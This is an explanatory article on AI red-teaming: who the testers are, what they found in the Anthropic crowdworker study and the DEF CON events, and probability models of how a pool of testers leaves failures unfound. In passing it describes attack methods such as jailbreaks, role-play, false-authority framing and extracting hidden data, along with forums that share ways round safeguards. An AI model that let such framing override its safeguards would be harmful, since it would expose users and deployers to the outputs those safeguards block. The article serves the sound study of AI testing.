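# Who red-teams AI systems, and how the choice of testers shapes what is found

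## What is red-teaming, and where can the choice of testers matter?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly in order to find its faults before they do harm. A tester might try to get a chatbot to insult an ethnic group, give dangerous medical advice or reveal a stranger's private data. *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, describes this work as traditionally a job for security engineers inside a company. Today the testers also include invited experts, volunteers and crowdworkers (people paid by the task through online labour platforms).

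The most quoted official definition of AI red-teaming, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", comes from a US executive order of October 2023 that is no longer in force. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this wording leaves much open, including who besides the developers should take part and what should happen to the faults they find.

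### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming is older than its name. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites Micah Zenko, a historian of red teams, who traces the practice to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church appointed a "Devil's Advocate" to argue against candidates for sainthood. Accounts differ on where the colour comes from. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Other accounts trace it to the Cold War, when American military simulations used red for the Soviet Union.

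Red-teaming took on a wider purpose after intelligence failures. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israel set up a unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. The US Defense Department established formal red teams after the attacks of September 11, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own plans. These red teams were meant to counter groupthink, so they were useful only if their members thought differently from the planners.

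Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified systems. Commercial "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018, which at first looked mainly for conventional security holes and ways to fool image or text classifiers. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the term much more widely known. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that August over 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

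The meaning of red-teaming has shifted. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that typing prompts into a chatbot is closer to stress testing than to breaking into a network. Majumdar and his co-authors complain that red-teaming once meant thinking critically about a whole plan but has narrowed to looking for flaws in a single model. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that in most exercises, organisers gather a group, give it access to a system, ask it to provoke bad behaviour and then analyse the results. Members of the public take part only once the system exists, too late to influence what gets built.

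Even practitioners disagree about what red-teaming is. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a tester at an outsourcing firm spoke of simulating hackers, while a risk manager described "testing in advance to avoid AI output harmful content", which sounds much like content moderation.

### Benchmarks, moderation and rating

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. Because every model gets the same test, the results can be compared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names adaptability as red-teaming's main advantage over benchmarks, because a tester can design each new input in response to what the system does. Bullwinkel and her co-authors add that a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. To find out whether a language model could run a telephone scam by itself, Microsoft's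 team built a working demonstration with speech software.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated methods have made some red-teaming hard to tell from safety benchmarking. Much of the work now consists of building datasets of hostile prompts, which other teams reuse. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, and two saw it as detecting bad content against labels fixed beforehand. When another team runs a saved set of prompts unchanged on a later model, the search has become a benchmark, and it omits whatever the original testers didn't think of.

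Platforms pay content moderators to review material that may break the rules. Users have usually posted that material already, whereas a red-teamer has to create it. But Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, find that both kinds of work address nearly the same concerns, from hate speech to self-harm, and that both at first relied on a company's own engineers to decide what counted as harmful.

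Rating is narrower still. A rater (many papers say "annotator") judges whether a given output is harmful, and need not have helped produce it. One person can do both jobs, as in an early Anthropic project where several hundred crowdworkers provoked a chatbot and then judged its replies. Red-teaming by hand always involves some rating, because the tester has to decide whether an answer is a fault.

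### Four steps from fault to finding

Red-teaming reveals a fault only if a tester tries the topic on which the system fails, elicits the bad output, recognises it as bad, and reports it to someone who can act. Each step can go wrong, as the example of a regional insult shows.

Singlish is an English-based creole, widely spoken in Singapore, that borrows from Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. Foo and Khoo (2024) give the example of "ceca" in *LionGuard*, a study from Singapore's government technology agency. The letters stand for the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement, a free-trade deal between Singapore and India, but in Singlish the word is also a slur for Indian nationals. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a lively forum post about office life in Singapore, and the chatbot applies the word to a colleague.

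The choice of testers can affect which prompts get tried. A tester in Ohio working through a list of notorious American slurs has little reason to ask about offices in Singapore, and short sessions make such questions less likely. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers, who had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task, tended to stay with subjects where bad outputs came easily. Risks that took more work to expose could go untested.

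**Elicit.** Raising the subject may not bring out the fault. A chatbot picks its words partly by chance, so the same request can produce the slur once and a harmless post the next nine times. Partly for this reason, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times when it checked an image generator for gender bias. Phrasing also matters. A request in standard English may get standard English back, while one in Singlish draws on the vocabulary of the forums. Few outsiders could write the Singlish version. Some faults appear only after several exchanges, yet 19 of the 22 practitioners in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had concentrated on single prompts.

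Once the word is on the screen, the tester has to **recognise** it as harmful. An outsider sees an odd abbreviation, perhaps looks it up, finds a trade agreement and moves on. Software is an unreliable substitute for local knowledge here. Foo and Khoo trained a classifier on Singlish forum posts, and it beat widely used moderation tools by 14% at separating safe from unsafe text and by up to 51% at naming the type of harm. Its training and test texts came from the same forums, which gave it an advantage, though familiarity with local talk is what the other tools lacked. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, later tested 13 moderation systems on more than 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and also saw performance fall markedly. Software can also flag too much. One language model that Foo and Khoo considered as a labeller marked almost every text as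 unsafe, and a real slur would be hard to pick out among so many false alarms.

This step matters more as developers automate the judging. In a survey of red-teaming tools, CSET found that over half of those able to run tests used an AI model to score the answers. None explicitly provided for a human scorer.

**Report.** A Singaporean tester who spots the insult still has to report it. If the instructions focus on weapons and violence, the tester may think a rude abbreviation is out of scope or too minor to write up. Ordinary users face a similar obstacle. ChatGPT lets them give an answer a thumbs-down and choose a reason from a menu, but Gillespie and his co-authors could not tell how this feedback reaches the designers.

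Finding a problem requires all four steps, so its probability can be no higher than that of the least likely step. Different abilities help at different steps. Skill with jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent) mostly improves the odds of eliciting something. It doesn't help a tester who never thinks of Singapore or doesn't know the word.

### Why open-ended systems lean on the tester's imagination

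Conventional software comes with some description of what it should do, and a bug is a departure from that description. The same input usually produces the same bug, and anyone can recognize a crash. Bullwinkel and her colleagues make a similar point about traditional security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and grade for severity fairly easily. Testers are less certain about a harmful answer from a generative model. They may not know how often the prompt will produce such an answer, why it did so, or which other prompts would do the same, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the answer was harmful at all.

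Chatbots also have far more possible inputs than anyone could test. A form on a website may accept only a date or a postcode, but a chatbot accepts anything a person can write. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and her colleagues interviewed called the set of possible prompts a "giant space" that nobody could ever cross. Testers therefore try only a sample, largely the prompts that occur to them. A red-teamer whom Gillespie and his co-authors quote proposed "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the trade.

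The Singlish case shows that this is only half right. Finding "ceca" requires remembering particular arguments on particular forums, and a sinister mind without those memories would not help. The user in the example also means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it, but that most safety research assumes an attacker. Automation does more to increase the number of tests than to supply ideas for them. Microsoft's tool, PyRIT, can vary a prompt and score the replies on a scale no human team could match, but as Microsoft describes it, a person still supplies the objective.

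### Is red-teaming partly for show?

Some critics doubt that red-teaming deserves the trust it gets. Feffer and colleagues ask whether it is "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, covering Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the DEF CON event. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The lack of withheld models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases came from public reports and news stories, and a model that was never released would seldom appear in either. Only half of the exercises published specific examples, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues object mainly to using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators. *Security practices in AI development*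 (2025) is harsher, and describes red-teaming as part of a pattern in which companies acknowledge a worry and then point to something they already do about it. The best argument for red-teaming also comes from Feffer and colleagues, who found that in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Those faults are real whatever the company's motives for looking, but a test that finds none deserves suspicion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

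### Does it matter who the testers are?

The value of a clean result depends on what the test could have found. CSET compares testing an AI system to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks and rope, it learns about its locks but not whether someone could talk a clerk into opening the door.

The choice of testers can limit what a test finds, just as the choice of tools can. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists the selection of testers and the blind spots in their tests among the field's open problems. A blind spot here is a kind of failure that one tester pool (everyone who takes part in a test) is much less likely to find than another would be. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) repeats a concern that teams without diversity will leave some kinds of harm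 unexplored and end up testing only for show. Social media offers a precedent. Gillespie and his co-authors recall that platforms that first relied on their own employees to judge content often underestimated the harm that women and racial minorities faced.

None of this settles the matter, because teams that differ in make-up usually differ in other ways too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a team's make-up as one influence on what a test covers, along with the instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers had less than an hour for a task, while expert teams had fewer limits on their time and sometimes got a version of the model without its safeguards. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. If the experts found different things, their extra time might explain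 it just as well as their expertise.

The first question is whether different people, with the same time, access and instructions, would find different faults. The second is whether anyone who knew the make-up of a pool of testers could predict which faults it would miss. The prediction looks easy for "ceca", which a pool with nobody who knows Singapore will probably miss. It is much less clear how many other failures are like that one, and whether the pattern extends to faults unrelated to vocabulary.

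## Who tests AI systems?

Predicting what a group of testers will miss requires knowing who is in it, but public information is incomplete. Anthropic published a table showing the sex, age, ethnicity and schooling of some of the crowdworkers it hired for a 2022 study. A year later, the organisers of the much larger DEF CON event published a head count and little else about who came. Many companies publish nothing, and a practitioner named Emily told Singh and colleagues that "we're lucky if [companies] put out a report".

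Testers fall roughly into six groups, and one person can belong to several. For example, Emma, an academic in the same interviews, helped design a public event and tested models under contract for several companies.

| Group | How people join | Example | What outsiders know about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | A developer employs them | Microsoft's AI red team | Security engineers and other specialists |
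| Invited experts | A developer approaches them | More than 50 people for GPT-4 | Mostly people with ties to English-speaking Western countries |
| Crowdworkers | They accept a task on a labour platform | 324 people for Anthropic | Of 115 who answered a survey, 82% were white, 52% were women and none was under 25 |
| Participants in public events | They turn up, or a sponsor brings them | 2,244 people at DEF CON in 2023 | About a tenth were sponsored students |
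| Bounty hunters | They respond to an offer of payment | 495 people at DEF CON in 2024 | Hackers at a security conference |
| Hobbyists | They start on their own | No reliable count | Very little |

### Employees and invited experts

Singh and colleagues report that most developers have small, hand-picked teams to test their models, and that these teams usually start after a system has passed other internal checks. A model builder they call Jasmine said her team runs a full exercise only for major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments.

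Employees know how a system works and usually have more access to it than outsiders do. Newcomers may not know where to begin testing, but testers who know a model very well may grow complacent and keep checking for the kinds of fault that have turned up before.

Employees may also react to an answer differently from the people it describes. Gavin, a cybersecurity practitioner, told the interviewers that it was "really hard to offend me", and that he didn't know where to draw the line for people who aren't white, middle-class, middle-aged men. One man's remark can't show what in-house teams look like overall, but a team of people like him could elicit a demeaning answer and see little wrong with it.

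Developers bring in outside experts partly to fill such gaps. The practitioners in the study wanted some testers who understood AI, some who knew a profession such as medicine or law, and some who knew from experience what a particular social group finds harmful. Roxana, a physician who also works on machine learning, had read many papers that judged medical models by their answers to licensing-exam questions. She thought those questions reflected little of what doctors do, and that a practising doctor would know better where a model was likely to fail.

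Invitations often go to people who already have a reputation in a field. Caroline, an artist and researcher who works on online gender-based violence, said that companies often ask civil-society groups in her field. Emma had an academic job, so she could treat testing as a sideline. She pointed out that the contracts are temporary and carry no employment benefits, which makes them a poor fit for anyone who needs a steady income.

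Some practitioners doubt that companies choose testers well. Zhì, who works on AI governance, complained that developers let outsourcing firms recruit people "off the street" with no background in testing AI. David, who audits algorithms, asked how anyone could know that a set of experts was representative enough to cover all the issues that matter. A developer with room for 50 people may have to trade the technical skill Zhì wanted against the wider coverage David wanted.

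### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented pool of testers. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. The workers made 38,961 attacks, and Anthropic released the conversations for other researchers to study. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the description of the workers is still useful.

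Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly", after first writing a short description of the plan. The assistant gave two possible replies to every message, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to catch a fault and gave Anthropic examples for training safer models. Most conversations lasted four exchanges or fewer. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Five conversations made up one paid task, and workers could do more than one task.

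The workers did not know which of Anthropic's 12 models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, with four versions of each size, and three of the four versions had some kind of safety measure. The workers judged about 35% of their attacks successful. Among the versions trained with human feedback, larger models were harder to attack, while the other versions showed no clear trend with size.

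Anthropic also asked the workers about themselves, and 115 of the 324 answered. Women made up 52% of this group and men 47%. Nobody was between 18 and 24, and only two people were 65 or over. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. When asked about their sexual orientation, 18% gave an answer other than heterosexual.

The group was much less mixed in ethnicity. The survey table lists 94 white respondents, or 82%, although the text of the paper gives 79%. Ganguli and colleagues compared their figure with a census estimate of 75.8% and concluded that white people were slightly over-represented. That comparison probably understates the gap, because their survey offered "Hispanic" as an alternative to "white", whereas the census estimate includes Hispanic people who describe themselves as white. Without them, the national figure was about 59%. Only one of the 115 respondents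 chose "Hispanic", although nearly one in five people in the US is Hispanic. Three chose "Asian".

A survey of workers can also give a poor picture of who wrote the attacks. About 50 workers, roughly 15% of the total, wrote around 80% of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The survey table doesn't show whether those 50 people were among the 115 who answered, so most of the attacks could have come from a single group, such as men in their early twenties, without the table reflecting it.

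Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each worker was at drawing out harmful replies and found that some were much better than others. Their main results about the models still held after they adjusted for these differences.

Anthropic had collected the attacks anonymously, so nobody could match them to the survey answers to see whether different kinds of people found different faults. A 2024 Google DeepMind study did record its testers' backgrounds, which made that comparison possible.

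### What the crowdworkers tried and what they left out

Anthropic gave the workers a few example topics and otherwise let them choose. It warned them that they might see upsetting material and told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Reviewers later sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by subject. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating came up most often. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Workers may have avoided some of these subjects because they found them distressing, or they may just have thought of others first, and it isn't possible to tell which from the counts.

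Some workers used a template to save time. They asked for an insult aimed at one group, then changed the group or the first letter of the insult and asked again. Each change added an attack to the total but barely increased coverage, the range of possible failures tested. A set of tens of thousands of attacks can therefore contain far fewer distinct ideas.

The clearest gap concerned programming. Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on the models' ability to write programs, such as requests for malicious software. They thought that more expert testers might have tried such attacks. The survey covered education but not programming experience, so its results could not have predicted the gap. Ganguli and colleagues also admitted that the instructions could have mentioned code, but they had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity.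 The gap might have come from the choice of testers, the instructions, or both.

In informal tests, a small group of Anthropic's own staff asked a model to play a malevolent character, and it produced offensive text that it might not have produced otherwise. The nearly 39,000 attacks in the released data include none of this type, which suggests that the choice of testers affects what is found. But the staff had probably spent far more time with the models, and they did not have to work through paid sets of five conversations.

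Experts who tested DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, that year also raised concerns about copyright and trademarks, which Anthropic's crowdworkers did not cover. The comparison proves little about the testers because the two systems were so different. Users can ask an image generator for a picture of a famous cartoon character, which makes copyright an obvious concern to test for.

Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether people agreed on which attacks had worked. Three reviewers scored each of the 1,000 sampled conversations. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.32 across the reviewers and the original attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure, and reached at most 0.55 when they left out the attacker. Judging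 some answers also took expertise that the workers may not have had, such as enough knowledge of chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

All the reviewers came from Upwork, and Anthropic stayed in touch with them through a shared chat channel. Fifteen people returned 49 short surveys about how the work made them feel. On a scale from 0 to 4, their ratings averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". Several said they enjoyed the work. The survey was optional and reviewers could skip any conversation after seeing a preview, so the ratings may leave out the people who liked the work least.

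### The crowd at DEF CON in 2023

At the 2022 DEF CON in Las Vegas, people experimented with an image generator at a demonstration stand. One organiser recalls in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* that visitors tested it for racial bias, gender bias and "all sorts of things I could not think of".

In August 2023, AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, joined two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, to run a much larger event in which participants attacked language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers counted 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days.

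About 2,500 people queued on the first day. Many were presumably at the conference already, but the organisers also tried to bring in people who would not normally attend. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. Black Tech Street, an organisation from Tulsa, Oklahoma, led more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the city's historic Greenwood district, according to the organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

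David Karnowski, a Long Beach City College student who came for the contest, said anyone could take part because competitors used words instead of code (Michigan Public, 2023). But participants also had to hear about the event and get to Las Vegas. Amari, another community-college student, told Singh and colleagues that many people in their community knew nothing about it.

The sponsored students made up about a tenth of the participants. The slides and press release give no overall figures for sex, age, ethnicity or country, so it is hard to tell how much the sponsorship changed the mix of participants. Cody Ho, who came first, studied computer science at Stanford with a focus on AI. The runner-up came from Berkeley and already knew something about generative models, and the third-placed competitor came from Seattle. Three winners are too few to represent all 2,244 participants, but they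 suggest that an event open to beginners can still reward people who know the subject.

Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 tasks as they could. The tasks included making a model reveal a hidden credit-card number and making it claim that one demographic group was less valuable than others. A participant who thought an attempt had worked submitted the conversation, and judges decided whether to accept it and award points. They accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, although the organisers' slides give 45.39%.

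Some tasks attracted far more effort than others:

| Task | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit-card number | 2,350 |
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 |
| Call one group less valuable than others | 773 |
| State a false demographic stereotype | 720 |
| Do something harmful in another language that the model would not do in English | 414 |
| Treat a minority group inconsistently through over-correction | 191 |

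Only 2% of conversations were on the language task, perhaps because few participants spoke a second language well enough to try it, or because it looked like a slow way to earn points. A high share is also ambiguous, because people who kept failing at the credit-card task may have restarted it several times. Still, the figures show that a large crowd can spread its effort very unevenly.

Testers succeeded most often at getting the models to make factual errors. ITPro Today reported success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. These rates combine results for very different products, because some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied models with extra layers of protection. The published data did not identify which was which.

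OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main results of the organisers' analysis. The most successful methods resembled ordinary use. Participants asked a model to play a role or write a story, or spoke as if they were an authority on the subject, and the model often went along with them. This supports Karnowski's point that a tester does not need to be a programmer. It also means that an ordinary user could prompt a false answer by accident.

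### How the contest shaped what the crowd could find

DEF CON attracts many teenagers, so the organisers of its red-teaming event had to choose tasks suitable for them. They avoided subjects that commonly cause distress and excluded image generators because they thought pictures would have a stronger psychological effect than text. They also had a therapist on call, whom nobody asked to see. These precautions were sensible, but the event could reveal little about the subjects the organisers avoided.

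The scoring also favoured some kinds of knowledge. In five of the tasks, participants had to produce a falsehood that a judge could check against Wikipedia, and two of those five dealt with American law or the rights of US citizens. GNAReddy, a community-college student at the event, asked a model about the small Indian town she comes from and got only a general answer. Few other people in the room could have spotted that failure, but a judge would struggle to check facts about a place that hardly anyone has written about.

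Judges need the right background too. A month before DEF CON, the organisers held a trial at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. One organiser could not grade several entries because he lacked the cultural knowledge to understand them, and he concluded that no single person could grade such a contest properly. Even if a varied group of testers elicits a fault, it can go uncounted because the judge doesn't recognise it.

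Other organisers have chosen their crowds more deliberately, gathering people whom a hacker conference would be unlikely to attract in large numbers. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials joined researchers and journalists to check what five leading models said about elections. SeedAI and Black Tech Street held an event in Greenwood where people tried out everyday uses of AI and looked for faults. One participant put the skill level in the room at "level zero to level one" and thought that beginners needed a gentler introduction. In 2026, the Singapore government agency IMDA ran the second edition of a multilingual challenge focused on the Asia-Pacific region.

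### Bounty hunters and hobbyists

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for fault reports that meet set rules. Companies used to be more likely to threaten hackers than to reward them. By the early 2010s, firms such as Google and Facebook had made bounties a normal part of software security, and some organisations now use them for AI. A developer that offers a bounty sets the rules but does not choose who responds.

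In 2024 the DEF CON organisers replaced the previous year's contest with a bounty. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had no fixed list of tasks. To earn money, they had to convince a panel that the model's public documentation needed more information about its purpose, capabilities or risks. A single embarrassing answer was not enough. The event drew fewer than a quarter as many people as the 2023 contest. The format may have put some people off, but the events differed in too many ways to be sure.

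Online prize contests work in a similar way and can be very large. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs them, held a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out harmful actions, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The figures don't include the number of participants or how many attempts each one made. If the effort was as concentrated as in Anthropic's study, a small minority of participants made most of the attempts.

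Skill varied widely in another contest, in which HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, set more than 200 players a series of increasingly hard tasks. According to HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, about 98% of active players completed the introductory task, but many solved little else, and only about 34% completed the last one. Only about 70 players could find the hardest faults, so a developer that goes by the number of testers may overestimate how many are that skilled.

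HackerOne and its rival Bugcrowd also survey the hackers who use their platforms. Self-selection affects these surveys twice, because hackers choose to join a platform and then choose whether to answer. Many of these hackers work mainly on websites and ordinary software, and their ages and countries may not match those of the people who test AI models.

Even less is known about hobbyists. Soon after ChatGPT came out, people set up forums to share ways around its safeguards. Hobbyists may not think of themselves as testers. Singh and colleagues cite a study which found that professionals look for ways a model fails, while people who write jailbreaks often just want it to do what they ask. Many hobbyists post under pseudonyms, and those who never post leave no public trace, so researchers have no list from which to draw a fair sample.

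### What a system card can reveal

Developers know much more about the experts they invite, and they decide how much to share. They can do so in a system card, a published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It had chosen them for their experience with particular risks, and this also favoured people with a lot of higher education or time in industry.

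That admission is more useful than a head count because it helps predict what the testers would find. A group with those ties would be more likely to know American slurs than to know what "ceca" means in Singapore. But "typically" allows for exceptions, and one Singaporean among 50 testers might be enough to find the word. To make a firmer prediction, an outsider would need to know which languages the testers spoke, which they used in their tests, and how many attacks each person made.

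## How can the choice of testers leave failures unfound?

A single Singaporean among OpenAI's 50 testers might have found "ceca", or might have missed it. The chance of success depends on the four steps from fault to finding. Multiplying them gives the probability *p* that one tester finds a given failure:

*p* = P(try) × P(elicit) × P(recognise) × P(report)

Each term is the chance of completing that step once the earlier steps are complete. For example, P(recognise) is the chance that a tester who has received a bad answer realises it is bad.

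A pool of testers gets more than one chance. Each tester misses the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If nobody's work affects anybody else's, all *n* testers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

### When testers won't look, or can't see

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system fails on a distressing subject. One tester in five tries the subject, half of those elicit the bad answer, half of those recognise it, and nine in ten of those report it. The chance that any one tester reports the failure is then *p* = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045. One tester working alone would probably miss it, but a pool of 100 would find it 99% of the time. If the subject is so unpleasant that only one tester in 50 will try it, *p* falls to 0.0045, even though the testers are as skilled as before.

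| Chance that a tester tries the subject | Number of testers | Chance that somebody reports the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 200 | 59% |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 99% |

Doubling the pool doesn't come close to making up for the reluctance. It takes about ten times as many people.

More time can help if every tester is slightly willing to try the subject. If each of the 100 testers gets ten sessions, with a fresh 2% chance of trying the subject in each, the pool's chance of finding the failure rises from 36% to 99%. Extra sessions help less if 2% of people are willing and the rest never are. A randomly chosen pool of 100 then has a 13% chance of containing nobody willing to try the subject, and that pool will miss the failure however long it works.

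Testers can have no chance of finding a failure if they don't speak the language needed to see it. Suppose each speaker of that language has a 30% chance of finding the failure. Ten speakers would find it 97% of the time, but a thousand non-speakers never would. A pool of 50 testers with only one speaker would miss it 70% of the time, so "at least one speaker" is a weak standard for coverage. A non-speaker with translation software might find the failure by luck, but if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a thousand of them would still find it less than 10% of the time.

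Anyone with a list of the testers' languages could have predicted the second failure, but the list would not help predict the first, which depends on what people are willing to type.

### Why similar testers add less than expected

The formula applies to one failure at a time. An organiser is more likely to know an average, such as the share of all failures that a typical tester finds, and putting an average into the formula overestimates how many failures a pool of testers will find.

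Imagine a chatbot with equal numbers of faults in standard English and in Singlish. An American tester misses 20% of the English faults and all of the Singlish ones, or 60% of the total. If two such testers' misses are unrelated among the English faults, both miss 4% of those and every Singlish fault, or 52% of the total. Ten such testers still miss half the total, because none of them finds any Singlish faults. If their misses were unrelated across all the faults, two testers would miss 36% and ten would miss less than 1%.

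Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would rarely fail together. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions of a program and a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Keeping the teams apart didn't prevent this, because some parts of the task were hard for everyone.

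Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended earlier work on this effect to teams that use different methods. Applied to two testers, A and B, their result is

P(both miss) = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same faults and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. For the two Americans it is 16 percentage points, which is the gap between 36% and 52%. Suppose a Singaporean with the opposite weakness replaces one of them, missing 20% of the Singlish faults and all of the English ones. The Singaporean still misses 60% of faults on average, but the covariance becomes minus 16 points and the pair misses only 20% of the faults.

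That example is too neat to be realistic, but an experiment on railway signalling software produced a milder version of the same effect. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed results from 63 computer science students who looked for eight faults planted in each of two programs. Researchers had trained 27 of the students to find faults by reading the code and 36 by running the program. Of the students who ran the program, 94% missed one fault that only 15% of those who read the code missed. Of those who read the code, 81% missed another fault that 28% of those who ran the program missed.

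| Pair of students | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|
| Two who read the code | 24.4% |
| Two who ran the program | 30.6% |
| One of each | 18.9% |

Readers did better than runners on average, yet a reader gained more from working with a runner than with another reader. If two readers' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have left only about 18% of the faults unfound. Littlewood and his co-authors prove that repeating one method always adds less than such a calculation suggests, unless every fault is equally hard to find. The mixed pair also did better on the program where readers and runners tended slightly to miss the same faults, so testers can be worth combining even when their weaknesses overlap somewhat.

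The experiment had only 16 faults, and the figures for pairs are calculated from individual results. It also compared ways of searching, not kinds of people. All the students studied the same subject, and different training was enough to make them miss different faults. A pool of testers can therefore vary in age, sex and ethnicity and still have a large positive covariance if everybody has learned the same techniques.

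### How many testers are really testing?

A head count is even less informative when a few people do most of the work, as about 15% of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers did when they wrote around 80% of the attacks. One way to adjust for this is to work out an effective number of testers. Take each person's share of the attacks, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

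The effective number of testers is 100 if 100 people each make 1% of the attacks, and 1 if one of them makes all the attacks.

If 49 people in Anthropic's pool split 80% of the attacks evenly and the other 275 split the remaining 20% evenly, the squares of their individual shares add up to about 0.0132, which gives an effective number of about 75. That is a maximum, because any unevenness within either group would lower it. Ganguli and colleagues' plot of attacks per worker shows that totals did vary within the busiest group.

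This concentration matters most when few people have the relevant knowledge. Suppose one person in 50 speaks a particular dialect. A random pool of 324 people will almost certainly include a speaker, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 49 busiest people speaks it. Testing in that dialect would then depend on the less active workers, and most of their attacks would probably be about something else.

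The effective number measures only how evenly people share the work, so 75 testers who think alike would get the same score as 75 who have nothing in common.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Organisers can't count the failures that everyone missed, but they can get some idea of how many remain by looking at the failures that hardly anyone found. Naturalists use similar reasoning to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) describes how Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he might find if he returned. If a collector has caught many species only once, there are probably many others still uncaught, but fewer are likely to be left if nearly every species has turned up several times.

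The statistician Anne Chao turned this reasoning into a simple formula in 1984. Let *f*₁ be the number of failures that testers have found exactly once and *f*₂ the number they have found exactly twice. The estimated number still unseen is at least

*f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

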